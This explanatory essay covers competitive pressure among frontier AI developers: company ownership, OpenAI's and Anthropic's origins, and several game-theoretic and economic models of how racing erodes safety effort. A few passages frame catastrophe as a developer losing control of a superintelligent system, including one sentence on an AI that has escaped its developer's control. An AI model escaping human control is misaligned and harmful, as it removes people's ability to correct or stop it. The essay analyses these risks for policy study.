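# Power, conscience and competitive pressure in the building of advanced AI

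## Who builds advanced AI, and where private gain parts from public interest

A handful of private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached is usually called a frontier developer. Leaders and employees of several of these companies have warned that the technology could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction, yet they keep building it. They usually explain that a company that slowed down alone would lose its place to a competitor, perhaps a less careful one. Critics answer that the same people stand to gain a great deal of money and influence by going fast.

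Commercial firms are developing AI while its risks are still coming to light. By contrast, the United States built the first nuclear weapons in a state programme, and private firms came into nuclear power about a decade later. Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease draw this contrast in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

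### The companies

Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses and software developers. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, put the proceeds at $81 billion, a record for a first public share sale, and Anthropic's spending commitments for computing power and infrastructure at $900 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board, while an entity that the seven founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder business. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the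 founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, and plans to go public in 2027. Its revenue was running at $50 billion a year by the end of September, according to press reports relayed in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and can replace them at any time. When this arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The Foundation's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves, since all but one were also to sit on the company's board, and one of those was due to leave it within a year.

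Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and can draw on the profits of Google's advertising and cloud business. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion from the public in June 2026. The newsletter article *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026) puts Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at about 84%. Facebook's owner, Meta, also builds advanced AI, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which release open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

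The rivals and the backers overlap considerably. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon had also agreed in February to put $50 billion into OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI and later $10 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft, OpenAI's old partner, joined the suppliers buying Anthropic stock. Google's stake means it profits when its competitor does well, which may soften the rivalry a little. But the suppliers' new shares carry no votes, and the money goes largely on more computing power. When Anthropic took its first formal step towards a listing in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) treated the contest to list first as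 a contest for chips, data centres and talent.

### How distrust of one developer produced the next

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and that November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity. When its founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, it was a non-profit with no duty to earn a return.

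Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI's origins went back to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission, so his account of how pure that mission was deserves some scepticism. The emails are better evidence because they weren't written for a jury, but the public can read only those disclosed in the litigation or released by OpenAI.

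They also show how quickly the new laboratory began to behave like a competitor. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day Altman, who had heard that DeepMind was about to make the whole team large counteroffers, suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February Musk was writing that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". OpenAI had no shareholders or product at this point. It added a for-profit subsidiary only in 2019, to pay for growth.

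Anthropic's founders then set up a rival to OpenAI, much as OpenAI's founders had set up a rival to Google. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to Contrary Research. Amodei said the group left because they all believed that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, but that computing power alone would not give models good values. Musk, who had fallen out with Altman and left OpenAI's board, started xAI in 2023.

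So founders motivated at least partly by safety kept starting well-funded competitors. It is quite possible that each of them judged the existing developers correctly and that the field still ended up moving faster than any of them wanted. We can't know what would have happened without them. Google on its own might have moved slowly, or just as fast with fewer people watching.

### Costs that fall on other people

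An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Suppose a developer skips some tests and releases a model a month early. If criminals then use the model to break into hospital computer systems, the developer keeps the extra month's revenue, while the hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss.

Externalities can also be good, and one product can produce both kinds. Deutscher describes GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI launched in November 2026. OpenAI's engineers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop 948 exploits, or working methods of attack, against the Linux operating system. Fixing the flaws would benefit every Firefox user, including those who never pay OpenAI, but everyone who depends on Linux would suffer if the exploits leaked.

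Customers close some of this gap. Gertz and Kilcrease expect governments and businesses to be fairly cautious buyers, which gives developers a commercial reason to invest in safety. They are less hopeful about consumers, who often cannot judge what they are buying and whose use of it may hurt third parties. They also worry about systems that a developer runs only internally, because outsiders can see little of what happens there.

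Where customers do not close the gap between private gain and public interest, developers may face a collective action problem, in which all would gain by acting together but each has reason not to act alone. This can lead to a race to the bottom. Each company lowers a standard because its rivals might, until all are below the level they would prefer. The time a company spends testing a model before release is an obvious example of a standard that could fall this way.

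Competition also has public benefits. A developer that can lose its customers has to offer them better models at lower prices. Mowshowitz attributes the slowing of Anthropic's growth, to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, partly to users who disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's. Competition for users also spreads the technology. By February 2026 more than 9 million business users were paying for ChatGPT. Slower development can also do harm. If AI helps to find a treatment, a year's delay means that patients die whom it could have saved, and no company's accounts record those deaths either. A single dominant supplier could also become too big to fail, which Gertz and Kilcrease fear would weaken the government's control over it, although they add that having more suppliers makes it harder to agree on safety practice. The objection to competition is therefore fairly narrow.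 Competition does much less to prevent harm to other people than to improve what buyers can see and will pay for.

### Two games, and why it matters which one developers are playing

People who say that no developer can slow down alone often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the phrase in July 2026, after more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition for a coordinated way to slow development. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the label is often wrong.

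Two developers, A and B, each choose to hold back or to race towards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0. If one builds it and keeps control, that developer gains 100 and the other loses 100. But with probability *q*, the winner loses control and both score −900. When both race, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe.

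With *q* at 5%, a developer that races alone expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50, and its restrained rival expects −140. If both race, each expects −45. Each cell below lists A's score first.

| Catastrophe risk 5% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, −140 | −45, −45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (50 rather than 0) or races (−45 rather than −140). The same is true for B, so both race and get −45, when both would have got 0 by holding back. Cutting corners on safety has the same structure whenever it benefits a developer regardless of what its rival does.

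Now raise *q* to 20% and change nothing else.

| Catastrophe risk 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −260, −100 |
| **A races** | −100, −260 | −180, −180 |

Racing against a restrained rival now yields −100, compared with 0 for restraint, but racing is still the better reply to a rival who races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer the first.

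The switch comes where the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from catastrophe. If winning is worth *W* and catastrophe causes a loss of *D*, that point is *q* = *W* / (*W* + *D*), or 10% with these numbers.

The difference matters because the two games call for different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties because each side gains by breaking its promise. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat on a partner who is keeping the bargain, so the hard part, according to the essay, is for each side to verify that the other is holding back.

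The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, which the essay emphasizes because fear of losing is the usual argument for going on. But that fear still affects how much A must trust B. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were three times as bad, the game would still be a stag hunt, but that threshold would rise to about 62%.

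According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which would make AI development a stag hunt for anyone who thinks catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A leader who counted only personal losses might rate catastrophe as no worse than winning is good, and then the game would not become a stag hunt until the risk reached 50%. One reader of the essay added that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may put a very high value on getting it soon. For smaller harms, such as a wave of computer break-ins, the developer bears so little of the harm that the prisoner's dilemma looks like the better description.

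The players also need not agree about the risk for both to race. If A believes that it is 5% and B believes that it is 20%, A will race whatever B does, and B's best reply is then to race too.

### Rivals, money, influence and conscience

The tables represent everything a developer might want as a single number. In practice, that number combines at least three different pressures, which do not all respond to the same remedies.

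Competitive pressure is the fear of losing customers, staff or technical standing to a rival. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that such "race conditions" can produce reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. A limit that binds every developer at once would ease this pressure directly.

A company would face financial pressure even if it had no rivals. By Ortutay's figures, Anthropic has $900 billion in commitments and must spend $70 billion of that within 12 months. Its new shareholders will also want a return.

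Influence means the wish to decide how AI turns out, or to be listened to by those who do. This wish was there before the money. In 2016, Musk was frightened by what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A person who trusts nobody else with a technology has a reason to hurry, even with patient investors and the best intentions, and it is hard to think of a rule or corporate charter that would remove that reason.

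In contrast to all three, conscience here means acting on one's own judgement of what is right when the organisation's incentives point the other way. That judgement may be mistaken. A manager who orders more tests because a large customer insists on them is doing something useful, but is not acting on conscience in this sense because the incentives already favour the tests. Chief executives can act on conscience as well as junior staff. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that, in an interview on the day of the listing, Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared Anthropic to a driver who could do 200 miles an hour and chooses to do 90.

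Two months earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, writing that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year, drawn by its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

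## How a race shifts effort from safety to speed

The developers in those tables could only hold back or race, but real developers choose how much care to take, including how many weeks to spend on tests and how many chips and researchers to give to safety. Economists and philosophers have modelled that choice, and their models help to explain why a developer that fears an accident might still take less care than it would like.

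### What a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a number measuring how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

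Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the model calls enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Musk's fear of what DeepMind would do with the technology suggests an enmity towards the upper end of this range. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, gives reasons why enmity between firms might be lower. For instance, coming first may bring little advantage, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy that every firm depends on.

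Now suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader picks a safety level *s*. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ. It will stay behind as long as

*s* (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

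The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6. If the leader tried 0.7, the runner-up's expected payoff would be 0.35 from letting the leader win and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. Two teams with equal capabilities would take no precautions unless their enmity was zero.

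Armstrong and colleagues then assign each team's capability at random. When capabilities vary between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the best two of five tend to be closer in capability. Halving enmity lowers the risk for two teams to 42%. The risk also falls when capability varies more widely, since skimping on safety then makes less difference to who wins.

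Surprisingly, "Racing to the Precipice" finds that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. Suppose that capabilities vary between 0 and 2 and that two teams have an enmity of 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 33%, and if both capabilities are public, it is 42%. A team that does not know its own capability has little to gain from cutting safety, because the cut changes the result only if the teams are nearly level. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

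There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skimping on safety makes a big difference. Adding teams makes the race a little safer when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

Warnings about dangers can still reduce risk in a race, even though they may spur rivals on. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own work. If it warns the people who would have to defend against that capability, it also reveals its progress to its rival. The most advanced developers have the most to lose from being chased, so they withhold warnings more often. Ding nonetheless finds that voluntary warnings lower the expected risk of an accident whenever preventing the accident is the developer's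 only reason for giving them, because a developer that expected a warning to make matters worse would not issue it. This can fail to hold if someone pays developers to report, because they may then warn for the money.

### More firms, and a race that none of them values

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead have each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

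If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm has more rivals and so puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole then puts more into speed and less into safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school's news site, that a firm that stays out will suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

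Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 50, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for every firm, whoever causes it, and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if two rivals are racing regardless, a third firm expects −40 from staying out and −30 from joining with a one-in-three chance of winning the race. Its entry probably adds to the risk, but joining remains the better choice unless the risk rises above about 49%.

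These firms are in a stag hunt. Each would gladly stop racing if all the others did, but it races because it does not expect them to stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with mathematics economists use to study the timing of investments. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. If that is right, the risk of a larger catastrophe does not necessarily make anyone more careful.

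UChicago Harris reports that if one company can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should respond by slowing down too. Bueno de Mesquita also pointed out that companies may support common rules to relieve the pressure on themselves as well as out of public spirit. A chief executive who asks for regulation while spending billions on the race is therefore not necessarily hypocritical or selfless.

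Limiting the industry's resources may not help, however. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety. When there are more firms than the critical number, extra resources increase the risk.

### What the pressure to race consists of

Neither model separates the reasons for hurrying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to do so for the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers each choose a fixed share of their chips to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5% of the chips, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three stood to gain.

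The hazard is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one with unknown properties. Safety knowledge reduces both risks and builds up over time. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. Slower developers therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to its dangers.

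A developer will accept a month's delay only if the added safety outweighs what it would gain by arriving earlier. Arriving a month earlier brings its earnings forward, which Gan values at 0.25% of what it stands to gain. It also improves the developer's odds of winning the extra reward for commercial leadership, which is worth another 2.5%. A month is therefore worth 2.75% to a developer acting alone. But if only one of three developers delays, the total danger falls by a third as much as it would if they all did. So a lone developer will accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the accumulated hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points.

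If a common rule makes all three delay together, each benefits from the whole reduction in hazard and nobody's chance of the prize changes. The only cost is later earnings, so a 0.25-point cut in hazard is enough to justify the delay.

Gan attributes 0.25 of the 8.3 points to discounting (preferring money sooner), 0.5 to the hazard that each developer imposes on the other two but leaves out of its calculations, and 7.5 to the contest over the prize. This split makes the contest look more independent of that hazard than it is. The contest's 7.5 points are 2.5 points tripled only because each developer ignores the danger to the others.

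These thresholds lead to very different amounts of research:

| | Chips used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

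Ending the contest alone removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would remove, or 91%. But if each developer first had to count all the danger that its own research adds, risk would fall to 33% with the contest still running, and ending the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is about 65%.

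None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their chips into capability research, then calculated how strong the competition must be to make them do so. The 7.5 points are therefore what was needed to reach that half after counting the other reasons for hurrying, not a measurement of how much any company wants to win.

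The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the racing developers face a 25% risk rather than 75%, the contest accounts for an average of 44% of the gap, and the hazard that developers impose on each other accounts for more. Below about 12%, discounting and uncounted hazard alone would push developers past the assumed speed, so the model can explain that speed without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates should be lower than the figure that belongs in the model, because they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, but they are close enough to it to make it uncertain whether the contest is the largest part of the gap.

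The common rule deserves some suspicion too. Developers can finish in 69 months with 0.06% of their chips only because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months throughout, reaching nearly 3,000 times the starting amount. It's not obvious who would pay for that during an almost complete halt to research. The rule also isn't the best one for the public, because it maximises the developers' own expected earnings and leaves out the benefits to users and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

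Gan finds, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that more competitors mean more danger. Two developers would put 11% of their chips into capability research, three would put in 50%, and four would put in everything not reserved for safety. In Gan's model every newcomer brings its own chips, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model a fixed supply is divided among more developers. If each newcomer also brings its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, which had up to five developers.

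### Restraint, audits and open publication

In Gan's scenario, one developer achieves little by cutting its research to the level of the common rule on its own. Its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. More modest restraint achieves even less. If one developer goes down only to 10%, the others barely react, and the risk is 68%.

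Whether and how rivals react to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. They slow down if it is large compared with what every survivor gets anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between the two. The hope that caution will spread from one company to the next is therefore more fragile than the UChicago Harris account suggests, even before considering how developers might respond to each other over time.

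Audits have a different weakness. If auditors made every developer put 25% of its chips into safety research instead of 5%, Gan calculates that racing developers would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce it to 4%. Developers speed up because an extra month of delay removes less danger once they know more about safety, while the reward for being early stays the same.

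Much the same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they would speed up, and the risk would be 66%. Gan concludes that the audits in the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, can make the race less deadly without slowing it.

The calculation probably exaggerates how far developers would speed up. In it, they put 75% of their chips into capability research and 25% into safety, which leaves none for serving customers. They lose nothing by this in the model because it omits the revenue they would earn along the way. A company with Anthropic's spending commitments could hardly stop serving its paying customers.

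In its ideal form, open publication does much better. If every developer published its capability findings at once, all would work from the same knowledge. None could get ahead by doing more research, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also bring the next stage closer for everyone, so each would weigh the full danger against its own wish to arrive sooner. Gan shows that developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

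This need not contradict the finding that public information makes a race more dangerous, because different information is public in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams see how far ahead their rivals are but not how they got there, so a team can still win by skimping on safety. In the other model, developers share every finding, so none can gain a private lead. Real publication would fall somewhere in between, since a company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start and may also hold back its best work. Gan adds that foreign rivals could read the findings too, a possibility the model omits.

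### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

A developer also has to decide when to release what it has built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately and decide later. Nobody knows whether the products are safe. If a product turns out to be unsafe, its maker pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when the other firm follows.

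Their formulas can produce either of the two games from the previous section, depending on how much of the market the first firm keeps. Suppose the technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and testing always reveals whether they are safe. Suppose also that a safe product earns 1 in each period for a firm that has the market to itself, and that an accident costs the firm 1. The table shows what one firm can expect to earn.

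| Market share kept by the first firm | Both wait | It releases alone | It waits while its rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.225 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.175 |
| 70% | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.175 |
| 80% | 0.225 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.175 |

Waiting is always best for the two firms together, since a perfect test reveals everything that an early release would. When the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market, each firm waits whatever the other does. At 80%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and both release early. At 70%, they face a stag hunt, and each releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this middle case to the fear of missing out, and find that it considerably widens the range of conditions under which firms release too early.

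Competition can also make firms too slow, at least for their own good. If private tests miss a lot and the two products are similar, a firm can best find out whether its product is safe by letting the other firm release first. Suppose the chance of an unsafe technology is 59%, tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. Each firm would earn 0.115 if both released early and about 0.10 if both waited. But if only one waits, it can expect 0.164 and its rival only 0.066. So both wait, even though each would earn more if both released early.

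Waiting loses the firms money in this case, but it may not hurt the public. When an accident would do great harm to outsiders, Choi and colleagues find that society is better off if neither firm releases early, provided that later gains and losses don't count for much more than present ones. A company that holds back so that its competitor takes the first risk may therefore be doing the right thing out of self-interest. As the chance of an unsafe product increases, the typical problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, both firms wait, as they would if they had coordinated.

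When tests are good, similarity between products makes the rush to release worse. If one product passes, the other probably will too, so each firm can expect a competitor and has more reason to claim the market first. This complicates the case for open publication, which would probably make first movers less dominant but might also make the products more alike. Choi and colleagues hope that public support for openly available models would also reduce first movers' dominance.

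In this model, a firm can undo its mistake, which is the model's biggest limit. Withdrawing a product that gives dangerous medical advice stops the harm, but a firm could not withdraw an AI system that had escaped its control.

### Where the results would change

All four models assume that developers have a lot to gain by winning. In Gan's scenario, halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates cuts the share of chips used for capability research from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to everything, and argues that self-interest could lead governments to prefer a moratorium on superintelligence.

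The commercial evidence on whether a lead lasts is mixed. Anthropic's growth has slowed, which suggests that customers don't stay with a leader for long. But Choi and colleagues point out that leaders collect more data from their users, and that people find it harder to switch once an AI system has learned their habits. Most importantly, a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones.

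Developers will hurry if they believe in the prize, whether or not it is real. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes that AI companies are fairly rational and think that winning is "tantamount to deciding the fate of humanity". Evidence about market shares would be unlikely to change that belief.

The models also assume that developers can trade safety for speed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, more safety means less capability. For Gan, slowing down helps because it gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. If that knowledge did not accumulate, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The benefit of delay therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from existing AI systems. If they have to study stronger ones first, an extra year may be worth less than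 Gan supposes.

In these models, safety earns a developer nothing except a lower chance of disaster, but Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to want cautious suppliers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues more generally that safety and product quality are hard to tell apart. An AI system that invents legal cases or deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and a bad product, so for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to spend more on prevention. But the paper also argues that developers neglect research into catastrophic risks, and it cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers are unlikely to correct that neglect, because paying a careful developer extra does not protect them from a catastrophe that a careless one causes.

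## When rivals hold back, and when they do not

In most of the models so far, each developer fixes its pace or level of caution at the start and keeps to it. Real developers can watch each other and change course, so one may hold back because it expects its rivals to respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination should be so hard. In a second paper two months later, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

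### A safety threshold that keeps rising

In the second paper, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1 and outside either firm's control. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard, λ, of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The hazard can grow as the leader moves further beyond the threshold, but the examples here keep it constant.

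Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level advance to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If one is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. For two firms that start level at the threshold, each strategy has a simple value, measured in years of current profit:

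- pacing together is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β));
- racing together is worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing pays more when λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β), that is, when the hazard is greater than the extra profit growth from racing.

Suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.15. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. The firms are jointly better off pacing once the hazard exceeds this difference of 5 percentage points a year. The last column of the table shows which strategies are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by switching while the other did not.

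| Hazard beyond the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% a year | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

Racing can be in the firms' interest even at a risk of disaster that few other people would accept. A risk of 3% a year amounts to a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

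### Why racing can persist when both firms would rather pace

At a hazard of 10%, each firm would earn 50% more if both paced than if both raced. But a firm level with a committed racer cannot make anyone safer by slowing down, because the danger depends on whoever is in front. If it permanently slowed to the pacing speed, its position would be worth 3.3 years of profit instead of 6.7.

A leading firm can reduce the danger somewhat by waiting at the threshold until its rival catches up. But a year of racing instead of pacing gives it an extra half unit of capability, which raises its profit by about 15% if the rival's behaviour stays the same. It will therefore wait for a committed racer only if the hazard is above 15%, or (1 − *g*)α in general. If both firms raced, each would cancel much of the other's gain, so a hazard of 5% is enough to make pacing better for the two together. Between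 5% and 15%, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. Using different numbers, Fudenberg and Koh calculate one case in which a leader that paced until its rival caught up, and then resumed racing, earned 1.5% less than if it had never slowed.

The threat of a race is enough to keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as both have always done so, and races forever after any breach. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium, so a firm that carried it out would not be acting against its own interests. The firms need no outside enforcer, but each must be able to see a breach and must expect the other to pace from the start.

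Faster safety progress makes restraint easier in this model, whereas in Gan's model more productive safety research led developers to speed up. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, and at a hazard of 10% racing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms give up less by pacing because safety progress raises the speed at which they can develop without danger. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

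Firms can also miss their chance to pace. Existing models stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, so in a long pause the firms give up growth and get little protection at first. At a hazard of 10%, two level firms would rather keep racing if safety needed more than about 3.2 years to catch up. With these numbers, they would reach that point after racing for 3.2 years from the threshold.

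An agreement between firms could serve them both well and still put the public at risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that, at the same 10% hazard, the firms could earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing.

### What a rival cannot see

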